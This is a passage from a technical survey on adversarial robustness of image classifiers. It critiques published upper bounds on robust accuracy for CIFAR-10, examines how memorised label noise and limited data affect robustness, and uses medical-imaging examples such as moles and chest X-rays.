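For a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, half-spaces have the smallest neighbourhoods of any sets with the same probability, as in the earlier proof for two Gaussian classes. If a half-space has probability α, the share of inputs within an ℓ2 distance ε of it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε). A classifier with an error of 1% is therefore vulnerable on at least half of all inputs at ε = 2.33 and on at least 99% at ε = 4.65. A typical input with 3,072 values has length 55, so the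 larger of these changes is only about 8% of its length. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines this kind of geometry with optimal transport.

Concentration arguments count an attack as successful if the classifier's answer differs from the true label of the altered image. The usual definition, which certificates follow, uses the label of the original image instead. Pydi and Jog point out that the choice of definition can decide the result. On the striped data of the previous section, the classifier that follows the stripes has a robust accuracy of zero by the usual definition and 100% by the other. The definitions agree if small perturbations never change the true label.

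A perfect classifier has no error region, so concentration cannot limit it. Estimates of the limit must assume a minimum error rate, usually that of the best existing networks. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) estimates that a CIFAR-10 classifier that gets at least 8% of unaltered images wrong can have a robust accuracy of at most about 90% at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best network at the time had roughly that error rate and an accuracy of 66% under attack, so concentration explained only a small part of the accuracy it lost under attack.

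### Adding label uncertainty

Zhang and Evans attribute the weakness of this limit to the missing labels: it is calculated from the images alone, so it stays the same however people label them. The region with the smallest neighbourhood may lie deep inside one class, where no sensible classifier makes mistakes. With two Gaussian classes, for example, it lies in the outer tail of one class, far from the boundary between them.

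They therefore consider only error regions where the labels are doubtful. For each image, they define

label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the recorded label) + (largest share for any other label).

If the recorded label is "cat" and 60% of people answer "cat", 30% "dog" and 10% "deer", the uncertainty score is 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. A score of 0 means that everyone agrees with the recorded label, and a score of 2 means that everyone agrees on a different one.

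The scores come from CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which many people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. More than 80% of the images score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. The images that leading robust networks got wrong had average scores between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. When Zhang and Evans restricted the search to regions with an average score of at least 0.17, the ceiling fell from about 90% to about 82%.

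This lower ceiling is plausible, but nobody has proved it. The program searches for regions by adding one hypercube at a time, and if it misses a region with a smaller neighbourhood, the true ceiling is higher. The limit also does not cover classifiers that make fewer than 8% errors or whose mistakes fall on clearer images. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in Bunzel's comparison, with 75.3% accuracy under attack, misclassifies 6.4% of unperturbed images, so the limit does not strictly apply to it. Even so, the best measured figure has risen more than halfway from 66% to 82%.

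The method needs many independent labels for every image, which most datasets lack. Zhang and Evans tried to replace the human labels with a program that infers labelling errors from a network's predicted probabilities. On CIFAR-10, the images it flagged did not match those that people found doubtful.

### A much lower ceiling from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun calculate a ceiling of 67.49% for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of only 2/255. They offer it as an explanation for the slow progress of certified training, which by their account raised certified accuracy from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023.

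They start from the goal of robust training, which is for a network to give every point in the ball around an image the same label as the image. They model this by spreading each image's probability evenly over its ball, an operation called convolution, which blurs the distribution. Where the balls of differently labelled images overlap, the blurred data contain ambiguous points even if the original data had none.

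Zhang and Sun prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error. In two synthetic datasets of points in the plane, blurring with an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15 raises the error from 8.54% to 9.24% on Moons and from 5.39% to 9.66% on Chan.

The blurred Bayes error is the lowest error that any classifier can reach when each input receives a random perturbation from the ball. Worst-case perturbations cause at least as many errors as random ones, so this part of the argument yields a valid ceiling on robust accuracy of 90.76% for Moons and 90.34% for Chan.

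Zhang and Sun's further claim that the blurred data are the true target of robust training does not follow. Blurring measures average correctness over the ball, but a robust answer has to be correct everywhere in it. Their proof adds this stricter condition by rounding the average down to zero unless the whole ball is correct, but convolution then no longer describes the objective.

### A definition that label noise defeats

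Zhang and Sun use two definitions of robustness. Under the stricter one, a classifier is robust at an image only if its answers agree with every label that has a positive probability anywhere in the ball.

Random labelling errors make the strict standard impossible to meet. If clerks mislabel one image in 1,000 at random, every image has more than one possible label, and no single answer can match them all. Strict robust accuracy is then zero at every radius, including radius zero, even for a classifier that agrees with 99.9% of the labels and never changes its answers. Without clerical errors, the strict ceiling for the 1,000 moles at radius zero is 80%, because all 200 borderline photographs count as failures. The ceiling based on the Bayes error is 94%.

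In Zhang and Sun's experiments, a network with certified training on the Moons dataset had a certified accuracy of 84.24% by the usual definition. By the strict definition, its accuracy fell below 10⁻⁷ as they added test points, because more and more balls contained points of both classes. Zhang and Sun suggest that such drops may call for a different robustness requirement. The drop on Moons seems to come entirely from the definition.

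### A test with a known answer

The 67.49% figure uses the usual definition, so the problem with strict robustness does not affect it. To obtain it, Zhang and Sun blur the data, assign every point to its more likely class, and blur the result again. Points that now carry more than one class form a margin around the boundary. Their Equation 27 then gives

unavoidable error = share of the blurred data inside the margin + classification error of the blurred data outside it.

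We can test this equation on two equally common classes on a line, one uniform between −1.1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1.1, with a perturbation radius of 0.1. A threshold at zero classifies every input correctly, and no perturbation within the radius can move an input across it. The lowest robust error is therefore zero, and the transport formula gives the same value.

Equation 27 gives a different result:

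1. The first blurring extends the classes to the ranges from −1.2 to 0 and from 0 to 1.2. They touch without overlapping, so the Bayes error is still zero. Just to the right of zero, the density of the blurred data is 2.5x, and it is the mirror image on the left.
2. The second blurring extends each class by another 0.1, so both classes are present between −0.1 and 0.1. This is the margin.
3. The blurred data inside the margin have a total probability of 2 × (2.5 × 0.1² / 2) = 0.025.

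The equation therefore gives an unavoidable error of 2.5%, or a ceiling of 97.5% on certified accuracy, but the threshold at zero achieves 100%. The equation is wrong because it measures the margin against the blurred data, so inputs that have already moved by up to 0.1 must withstand a further change of 0.1. The calculated error falls to zero only when the gap between the classes reaches 0.3, although a gap of 0.2 is enough for perfect robustness.

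In other cases the equation is much further off. Take a long row of very narrow clusters, 0.21 apart, with alternating labels. A classifier with boundaries halfway between the clusters is perfectly robust at radius 0.1, but the equation gives an unavoidable error of about 90%. (Zhang and Sun's separate equation for strict robustness gives the correct answer of zero for the two intervals.)

### Does CIFAR-10 respect the ceiling?

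The ceiling could be correct even if its derivation is flawed, so it also needs to be compared with measured results. The highest certified accuracy at 2/255 in the earlier CIFAR-10 table is AD-CERT's 65.1%, which is below the ceiling of 67.49%.

Results under attack are evidence against the ceiling. The most robust network in Bunzel's comparison reaches 75.28% accuracy under attack at 8/255, four times the radius of the ceiling. An image that is truly robust at 8/255 is also robust at 2/255. For the ceiling to hold on these test images, the network must have classified at least 7.8% of them correctly under attack at 8/255 even though they have adversarial examples within 2/255. This is very unlikely, although attack results alone cannot rule it out.

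The estimate of ordinary ambiguity also looks too high. Zhang and Sun put the Bayes errors of CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, before any blurring, between 3.1% and 5.2%. But the best ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5% standard accuracy, which suggests a Bayes error of around half a percent or less, even allowing for some overfitting to a test set that researchers have used for years.

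The remaining error comes from how Zhang and Sun estimated the distribution of images. They used kernel density estimation, which places a cloud of probability around each known image and adds the clouds together. With 3,072 dimensions and only tens of thousands of images, the width of the clouds largely determines how much the classes overlap.

Yang and colleagues found that the closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞, about 27 times the radius of 2/255. If the smoothing were narrow enough, Equation 27 would therefore give no margin and a ceiling of 100%. The 67.49% ceiling depends on the choice of smoothing, and nothing in the images shows that this choice is right.

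### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

A follow-up paper, *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024), gives the same equation as the exact minimum error. It studies a weaker requirement called probabilistic robustness. An input passes if the classifier answers correctly and at most a share κ of the points in the ball receive a different answer. With κ = 0.1, up to a tenth of all perturbations may change the answer.

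The ceiling on probabilistic robust accuracy rises with the tolerance κ, because an input that counts as robust at one tolerance also counts at any larger one. Earlier work that Zhang and Sun cite found an accuracy loss of about 5% at κ = 0.1, compared with about 35% for certified training.

Zhang and Sun prove that the best classifier for this goal gives each input the most common answer among its neighbours. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a constant classifier also satisfies it. In practice, the result supports classifying each input by a vote over random perturbations of it, much as randomized smoothing does.

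They also show that every input that passes with such a classifier is robust in the ordinary sense within some smaller ball. Two nearby inputs have most of their neighbours in common, so the vote shares can change only gradually. In high dimensions, though, the smaller ball is tiny. For an ℓ∞ ball in 3,072 dimensions and κ = 0.1, their overlap argument guarantees a radius only about 1/3,000 of the original.

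Probabilistic robustness offers little protection against an attacker. As in the earlier argument about smoothing, take a classifier that looks only at the average of an image's values. Suppose an image has 3,072 values and their average lies 0.05ε from the boundary. If each value changes by a random amount between −ε and ε, the average moves with a standard deviation of ε/96, so the boundary is 4.8 standard deviations away. Fewer than one random perturbation in a million changes the answer, and the image counts as probabilistically robust even at κ = 0.000001. But an attacker can change the answer by shifting every value toward the boundary by just over 5% of the allowed amount.

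The weaker requirement makes more sense for accidental disturbances such as sensor noise, as long as the random perturbations in the test resemble the real ones. Zhang and Sun compare it to aviation safety, where regulators accept a small probability of failure.

### What can a dataset reveal about its own ceiling?

The calculations for CIFAR-10 disagree widely.

| Calculation | ℓ∞ radius | Ceiling on robust accuracy | Scope |
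|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting pairs, using Yang and colleagues' distances | 8/255 | 100% | the training images only |
| Concentration | 8/255 | about 90% | classifiers with at least 8% standard error |
| Concentration with label uncertainty, Zhang and Evans | 8/255 | about 82% | the same, if their mistakes fall on doubtful images |
| Equation 27, Zhang and Sun | 2/255 | 67.49% | every classifier, but the derivation fails |

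The true ceiling cannot rise as the radius grows, yet the lowest estimate is for the smallest radius. Each method has to make assumptions about the vast space between the known images, and its estimate depends heavily on those assumptions.

Disagreement among human labelers is an imperfect measure of ambiguity in images because it depends on what people can see. Zhang and Sun cite the finding that human annotators gave differing labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 images. Since a classifier can match 99.5% of the recorded labels, most of that disagreement does not limit accuracy. In medicine, images may be ambiguous even when readers agree, for example if every dermatologist calls a set of moles benign and biopsies find cancer in a few of them.

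A lower limit on the ceiling is much easier to establish than an upper limit, because any classifier's certified accuracy on new images is a lower limit, apart from sampling error. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT therefore proves that the ceiling is at least about 65%, and the attack results suggest that it is above 75%. No calculation in the table gives an upper limit that holds for every classifier on new images.

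To put an upper limit on certified accuracy, researchers need either to know how the images arise or to find conflicts in the data. With a large set of biopsied moles, they could look for photographs within 2ε of each other whose biopsies disagree. Matching these photographs into pairs tends to set the ceiling too high, so if many conflicts produced a low ceiling, that would be strong evidence of a real limit. If they found no conflicts, the ceiling could still be anywhere above the best certified accuracy.

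## Can a robust classifier be learned from wrong labels?

A clear image with a wrong label still has a right answer, unlike an ambiguous image, and a learner may recover that answer from similar images. Modern networks make this harder because they have so many parameters that ordinary training usually fits every training label exactly, including the wrong ones, which is called interpolation.

### How one memorised error spreads

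*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier that is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled training images, where it repeats the wrong label. A new image almost never coincides with a training image, so standard accuracy is close to 100%. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. But an attacker can change any image within ε of a mislabelled training image into that training image, which the classifier gets wrong.

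Suppose images fall into ten equally common clusters, each from a single class and small enough to fit in a ball of radius ε/2. Any two images in a cluster are then at most ε apart, so one memorised error makes the whole cluster vulnerable. If clerks mislabel 1% of images at random, 5,300 training images contain about 53 wrong labels, or five per cluster. The chance that at least one cluster has no wrong labels is about 5%. Otherwise, robust accuracy is zero, although standard accuracy can still be 100%. Sanyal and colleagues prove the general version of this result for every classifier that interpolates, meaning it fits every training label, even the wrong ones.

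One experiment trained a network on 4,000 images made by adding random pixel noise to copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, with some of the labels flipped. With little pixel noise, the copies were too similar for the network to memorise the wrong labels, and it stayed accurate and robust. With more noise, it memorised all the wrong labels, and for a range of flip rates, test error stayed near zero while error under adversarial attack rose sharply.

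The adversarial examples clustered around the mislabelled training images in the network's internal features. After 20 training steps, the network had learned the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, when it had learned both.

Training on attacked images prevents some of this memorisation. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images, and an ordinary network fitted all of those labels. A network trained against attacks of radius 0.3 misclassified 997 training images, of which 994 had random labels. About a tenth of the 9,000 random labels are right by chance, which leaves some 8,100 wrong ones, so the robust network still memorised about seven in eight of the wrong labels. The effect is much smaller than Sanyal and colleagues suggest when they take this as evidence that robust training ignores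 label noise.

Robust training also fails to fit some images that are correctly labelled but unusual. On CIFAR-10, training against attacks of ℓ2 radius 1 reduced accuracy on the training images from 99.98% to 86.0% and on test images from 95.3% to 81.6%. Sanyal and colleagues found pairs of nearly identical images, one from the training set and one from the test set, that the robust network got wrong and the ordinary network got right. A rare image that appears only once in training is hard to distinguish from a labelling error. In medicine, robust training could therefore lead to more errors on unusual tumours while barely changing average accuracy.

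### How many images make the damage certain?

Real images may not form neat clusters. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, prove a result for any distribution with two classes. Choose a region of image space that contains a share μ of all images, and let N be the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover it. Each training label is wrong with probability η, independently of the others. If the number of training images m satisfies

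m ≥ (8N / (μη)) × ln(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has a robust error of at least μ/4 at radius ε.

The proof relies on balls that each contain many images of one class. With enough training images, each ball contains at least one with a wrong label, which makes the images of that class in the ball vulnerable. Any noise rate above zero is enough, but halving the rate doubles the number of images required. For the ten clusters, with δ = 5%, the formula requires about 48,000 images and guarantees only that the robust error is at least 25%. This is weaker than the earlier result because the theorem assumes much less about the data.

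The number of balls is a serious limitation in high dimensions. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.2, covering every possible 784-pixel grey image takes 5⁷⁸⁴ balls, or about 10⁵⁴⁸. Actual digits occupy a tiny part of that space, so covering them takes far fewer balls, but that number can still exceed the size of any dataset.

Paleka and Sanyal checked whether a lower effective dimension k could explain the damage measured on CIFAR-10. If so, the required number of images would grow as 1/(ηεᵏ), where η is the noise rate and ε is the radius. In the experiments, 10% noise at radius 0.004 did as much damage as 70% noise at radius 0.001. A fourfold change in radius therefore offset a sevenfold change in noise, which gives k = 1.4. Photographs surely vary along more dimensions than that, so the theorem does not explain the measurements.

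A better proof would not help without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show that, for points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions with a simple threshold as the true rule, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy labels and still have almost no robust error. For d = 50,176, the number of pixels in a 224 by 224 grey image, that is more than 10²⁰⁰ labels. The points lie so far apart that a tiny pocket around each wrongly labelled point affects almost no other input.

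CIFAR-10 is similarly sparse. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between test images and training images with a different recorded label, and all were at least seven times the usual attack radius. The few mislabelled images can therefore harm test images only if the network surrounds them with pockets much larger than it needs to fit their labels.

Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks do form such pockets, and illustrate this with data on a horizontal line in a plane. The region that a classifier assigns to a wrong label can be shaped like a T, with a narrow stem on the line and a wide bar just above it. Almost no unaltered inputs fall in the stem, but a small upward push moves many into the bar. A classifier without the bar would fit the same labels and be far more robust. If so, the damage comes from how networks fit wrong labels, which a better training method could change.

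### Are random errors the worst kind?

An attacker can choose which training labels to corrupt. Paleka and Sanyal compare this with flipping labels at random at the same rate. Random flips cause at least half as much robust error as the most damaging poisoning, if the attack radius is doubled and the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor. Random errors are therefore close to the worst kind for a classifier that interpolates, meaning one that fits every training label.

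Human labelling errors reduce robustness less than random errors do. Paleka and Sanyal trained networks to fit every label in versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled, with error rates of about 9% and 40% respectively. On both datasets, these networks were more robust than networks trained with random errors at the same rate. On CIFAR-10, the network that memorised the human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

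People tend to mislabel unusual images, which have few close neighbours. Suppose half of all moles belong to 10 common types and the other half to 10,000 rare types. Suppose also that 100 of the 10,000 photographs in a training set have wrong labels, and that memorising one wrong label makes the classifier vulnerable on every mole of that type. If the errors are random, about 50 fall on the common types, five on each, and the classifier becomes vulnerable on roughly half of all moles. If all 100 fall on rare types, it becomes vulnerable on at most 100 of those types, or 0.5% of all moles.

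Medical datasets contain both random and systematic label errors. In CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports. Attaching a report to the wrong patient is close to a random error. But if the program misreads a phrase such as "pneumonia cannot be excluded", it makes the same mistake every time the phrase occurs. A radiologist may also leave out an old finding that the referring doctor already knows about, and the program may then record it as absent.

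Human graders usually label photographs of the retina, and they can disagree about how advanced a patient's eye disease is. If three graders each err on 10% of images independently, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8%. If all three overlook the same faint haemorrhages, voting does not help. Disagreement between graders can reveal their independent errors, but not errors they share.

Systematic labeling errors affect a classifier differently from random ones. If 60% of faint pneumonias are labeled "healthy", a learner that fits the most common label among similar images will classify them all as healthy. It can do this without forming small pockets around individual images, so the resulting classifier may be very robust. Its wrong predictions could even have valid certificates, and training on more images with the same kind of labels would only reinforce the error.

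### The law of robustness

Fitting random errors also requires a score that changes quickly between similar images. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, calculate how quickly for a model with p parameters, trained on n images with d dimensions each. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label once the image is known. If the model's mean squared training error is σ² − g, where g is positive, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is at least of order

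(g/σ) × √(nd/p).

The formula omits a constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes bounded parameters and data that satisfy isoperimetry, meaning that a function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all inputs. Gaussian data, points spread evenly over a sphere, and mixtures of a limited number of such distributions have this property.

The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Its values are nearly constant, so the probability that it matches all n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). Ignoring logarithmic factors, a model with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ distinct functions. For there to be a reasonable chance that at least one of them fits the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the law.

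A smooth fit therefore needs about nd parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke show that this many is also enough. A model can store every training image and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump at each image.

CheXpert has n = 224,316 images, each with d = 50,176 pixels at 224 by 224 resolution, so nd is about 11.3 billion. But the images vary in far fewer than 50,176 independent ways, because neighbouring pixels are nearly equal and all chests have the same basic layout. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the law holds with this smaller effective dimension in place of d, and prove that it does for some curved surfaces. They cite estimates of the effective dimension of slightly more than 10 for MNIST and about 40 for ImageNet.

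| Dimension assumed for the X-rays | Value of d | Parameters for a smooth fit (nd) |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel counts separately | 50,176 | 11.3 billion |
| About a hundredth of the pixel count | 500 | 112 million |
| The estimate for ImageNet | 40 | 9 million |

The true value could lie anywhere in this range. Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with an earlier experiment on MNIST, in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. The law predicts 1 to 10 million parameters if the effective dimension is between 15 and 150. They call the comparison highly speculative because the experiment measured robust accuracy in ℓ∞, while the law concerns the Lipschitz constant in ℓ2.

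Even the largest figure in the table doesn't rule out useful certificates for smaller networks. For example, if labels are +1 and −1 and 5% of them are wrong at random, the noise level is σ² = 4 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.19. For a perfect fit, g equals σ², so the factor g/σ is σ, or 0.44. If every pixel counts as a dimension, the law gives a Lipschitz constant of about 0.44 × √(11,255/8), or 16, for a network with 8 million parameters.

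This value assumes the inputs have a length of about 1. If each pixel typically differs by 0.2 from its value in the average X-ray, the actual length is 0.2 × 224, or about 45. The score can therefore fall from 1 to 0 over an ℓ2 distance of about 45/16 = 2.8, which is larger than any radius in the earlier tables of certified accuracy. The omitted constant makes this estimate rough, but at small radii the law is much less restrictive than the figure of 11 billion suggests.

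The bound also depends on the noise level, σ. Reducing random errors from 5% to 1% lowers σ from 0.44 to 0.20 and halves the bound. If errors are purely systematic, so that every image determines its recorded label, even a wrong one, σ is zero and the law sets no limit. Ambiguity counts as noise, because σ includes label variation from both unclear images and careless labelling.

Later papers examine the assumptions. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) explains that isoperimetry improves on standard probability bounds only for functions whose Lipschitz constant is below about √d. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) studies more general data. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) studies two-layer networks with weights of any size, a case Bubeck and Sellke left open.

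The law matters most for Lipschitz certificates, which use the steepest slope anywhere in the network. A single memorised error in a crowded region can increase that slope and shrink the certified radius of every image. Randomized smoothing is much less sensitive to small pockets of wrong predictions. If the noise added to each value has a standard deviation of σ = 0.25, a noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image typically lies at a distance of about 0.25 × √3,072 ≈ 14 from the original. A small pocket around one image contains almost none of these copies, so it barely affects the vote. Smoothing loses this advantage if the base classifier has learned to give the wrong label to all of an image's noisy copies.

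### When does an exact fit hurt?

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, calculate the lowest worst-case error that any interpolating method can achieve when predicting a number from noisy data. They assume that the true function is smooth and that the inputs are spread over a d-dimensional unit cube. For a method that fits every training value to within δ, interpolation adds one term to the error. Each new input contributes the square of the largest amount by which any noise value among the training points within the attack radius r exceeds δ, and the term is the average of these contributions over all inputs.

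If δ is above a constant times √(ln n), this extra term is negligible, so a loose fit does no harm. If δ is small, the harm depends on n × rᵈ, which is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. Once this number reaches about 1, the error stops falling as the dataset grows. Beyond about ln n, the error rises, because a larger dataset also contains more large errors to memorise.

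Peng and Yang showed this on simulated data with one input variable. At r = 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 to 300 points raised one interpolating method's error under attack from 1.23 to 2.25, while the error of a similar method without interpolation fell from 0.19 to 0.12.

They conclude that no interpolating network can achieve the best possible robustness, whatever its architecture. For images, the loss of robustness may be very small in practice. The critical radius is about n^(−1/d) for n training points in d dimensions. With 224,316 training points, it is 0.002 in two dimensions but 0.73 in 40, which is most of the range of each variable. If chest X-rays vary in about 40 independent ways, an attacker limited to small changes will almost never reach a memorised error.

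Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues found in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (2021) that fitting the training data exactly can make a model less robust even if every label is correct. They study a linear function with more features than training examples, so many different functions fit the data. The usual choice is the one with the smallest coefficients, which gives some weight to irrelevant directions. An attacker can exploit that weight by changing the input only in directions that don't change the true answer.

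Their formula for the error under attack shows how large the effect can be. With four times as many features as examples, the interpolating function has a squared error of 0.75, compared with 1 for always answering zero. Under an ℓ2 attack of radius 0.4, its error rises to 1.02, which is worse than ignoring the input. Halving all its coefficients, a crude form of regularisation, gives an error of 0.81 without an attack and 0.94 with one. The smaller coefficients fit the training data less well, but they also reduce how much an attack can change the output.

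Results differ for linear models trained on noisy labels. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, prove that in regression, when overfitting is benign for standard error, the function with the smallest coefficients that fits the training data exactly is always vulnerable to attack. Under suitable conditions, no amount of ridge regularisation, which penalises large coefficients, makes both standard and adversarial error small. But Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, show that linear classifiers trained on attacked data can memorise noisy labels and still be nearly as accurate and robust as possible if the perturbations are moderate. The results probably differ partly because a classifier only has to put each training point on the side of the boundary that matches its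 label, whereas regression has to match an exact value.

### Learning the right answer from noisy labels

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the network has memorised the wrong labels. Bubeck and Sellke point out that their law does not apply to a model whose training error stays at the noise level. Peng and Yang tested early stopping on a network that predicts the fuel consumption of cars from their weight and horsepower. Between 30 and 1,000 passes through the training data, standard error rose by 14%, while error under attack at r = 0.1 more than doubled, from 1.31 to 3.04. Robustness was best after 20 passes and standard error was lowest after 30, so a developer who monitors only standard error would stop too late.

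If label errors are random and their rate η is known, a developer can correct for them when choosing the stopping point. On images kept out of training, let A be the share where the classifier's answer is stable and agrees with the recorded label, and B the share where it is stable and disagrees. For two classes with the same error rate, the true robust accuracy is, apart from sampling error,

((1 − η)A − ηB) / (1 − 2η).

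With η = 10%, A = 72.5% and B = 12.5%, the formula gives 80%. It works because random errors move a known share of correct answers from A to B and the same share of wrong answers from B to A. As η approaches 50%, the denominator approaches zero and sampling error grows, so the correction requires more images. The formula fails if the errors depend on the image, as systematic errors do.

An efficient algorithm can provably learn robust linear classifiers, called halfspaces in this literature, from labels that are sometimes wrong. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, assume that some halfspace would be perfectly robust on the true labels and that each recorded label is wrong with probability η, which is below 50%. Their algorithm finds a classifier whose robust error, measured against the noisy labels, is at most η + τ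 for any chosen tolerance τ. Its running time is polynomial in the dimension, 1/τ, 1/(1 − 2η) and one over the perturbation radius, according to *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023).

This guarantee also limits the robust error on the true labels. Where the classifier is correct and robust, the recorded label disagrees with it only with probability η. Everywhere else, the classifier makes a robust error against the recorded label with probability at least 1 − η. The true robust error is therefore at most τ/(1 − 2η). If 20% of labels are wrong (η = 0.2) and the tolerance τ is 1%, this bound is 1.7%, so an efficient learner can still recover an almost perfectly robust classifier.

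Worst-case noise, where an opponent chooses which labels to change, is much harder. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2020) studies an easier goal, in which the learned halfspace may have a slightly smaller radius and a slightly higher error than the best one. With inputs scaled to a length of at most 1 and an attack radius γ, the paper's algorithm takes time exponential in 1/γ² for ℓ2 attacks, and 1/γ² is 100 when γ = 0.1. For ℓ∞ attacks, the time grows as the dimension raised to a power proportional to 1/γ². Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm that must output a halfspace can do substantially better for ℓ∞.

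The constraint here is computing time rather than data, since the number of images required grows only with the logarithm of the dimension. The lower bound applies only to halfspaces and to the hardest possible data, so it doesn't show that a neural network must fail on X-rays. As far as these theorems go, a robust classifier can still be learned despite random labelling errors, but learning it takes more images, parameters or computing time. More computing can't correct systematic errors, which the labels repeat consistently. Correcting those requires better labels, such as biopsy results for some of the images.

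## How much data does a robust classifier need?

Even if every label is correct, a training set may have too few images to produce a robust classifier. Medical datasets are often small, especially for rare diseases, so it matters whether robustness requires twice as many images as ordinary accuracy or a hundred times as many.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, use a simple model to compare how much data ordinary and robust classifiers need. Two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1, each follow a spherical Gaussian distribution in d dimensions. The positive class is centred at a vector θ of length √d, so a typical entry of θ has size 1, and the negative class is centred at −θ. The noise in each entry has standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to d^(1/4). The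 learner must estimate θ from examples.

The simplest method is to multiply each example by its label and average the results. This gives a vector w, and the classifier outputs the sign of w·x.

Suppose every entry of θ is 1 or −1 and σ is half of d^(1/4). A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072, so σ is about 3.7. With one training example, the noise in each entry of w is almost four times as large as the signal. The errors in different entries mostly cancel, so the classifier is still right about 99.99% of the time. A new positive image scores about 3,072 on average, with a standard deviation of about 800.

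An attacker can stop the errors in w from cancelling by changing every entry of the input by ε in the harmful direction. This lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute values in w, and noise in w makes that sum larger. With one training example and ε = 0.5, the score falls by about 4,700 and robust accuracy is about 2%. Averaging n examples divides the noise in w by √n. With 14 examples, the noise is about as large as the signal, the same attack lowers the score by 1,800, and robust accuracy is above 99.99%.

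| | 32 × 32 colour | 512 × 512 greyscale |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values, d | 3,072 | 262,144 |
| Noise, σ | 3.7 | 11.3 |
| Standard accuracy from one example | about 99.99% | about 99.99% |
| Robust accuracy from one example, ε = 0.5 | about 2% | 0% |
| Examples needed to reduce the noise to the size of the signal, σ² | 14 | 128 |

The larger image needs about nine times as many examples, which is the ratio of the two values of √d.

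No learning algorithm can avoid this growth. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a robust error of almost 50% if the number of examples is below a constant times ε²√d / ln d. Their proof draws θ at random. After seeing the training data, the learner has a best guess m for θ, and the remaining uncertainty is the same in every direction. Given this data, the next positive image follows a distribution centred at m, and the next negative image follows the same distribution centred at −m. If no entry of m exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive image and add it to every negative one. Both distributions are then centred at zero and identical, so no classifier can tell the two classes apart.

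The attacker needs only the training data to compute m, so the same perturbation works on every image of a class and against every learner. A new scanner that accidentally shifted the images of each class by the same amount would do the same damage.

### Why the numbers do not carry over to real images

Even within the model, the theorems are much more informative about how the number of examples needed grows than about the number itself. For noise of at most d^(1/4)/32, Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64ε²√d examples are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. At ε = 0.25, this is 222 examples for the small image and 2,048 for the large one. The lower bound, including its constant, is ε²σ²/(8 ln d). It gives 0.05 and 0.3 examples for the two images in the table, so it doesn't rule out any training set size.

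Real images also differ from the model. As with smoothing, extra pixels that add no information should not make robustness harder to learn. A real class contains many kinds of image rather than one cloud, which probably raises the number of examples needed. But Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy than the model assumes, and that a learner with prior knowledge could do better. The lower bound applies to a learner that treats every direction of θ as equally likely, whereas the design of an image network already reflects some knowledge of images.

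Robustness does not always require extra data. In a second model, every pixel is either 1 or −1, as in a black-and-white drawing. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each pixel back to 1 or −1 can be robust after one example, at any ε below 1. Adding a similar step to networks for handwritten digits greatly reduced the number of images they needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, and it would be poorly suited to X-rays, where the information is in the shades of grey.

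The experiments on photographs match the general prediction. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on attacked images classified its training set almost perfectly even under attack, but its accuracy under attack fell to 47% on new images. Its standard accuracy on new images was about 87%, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to generalise. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving with more training data long before accuracy under attack did.

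### Learnable, but perhaps not within the chosen class

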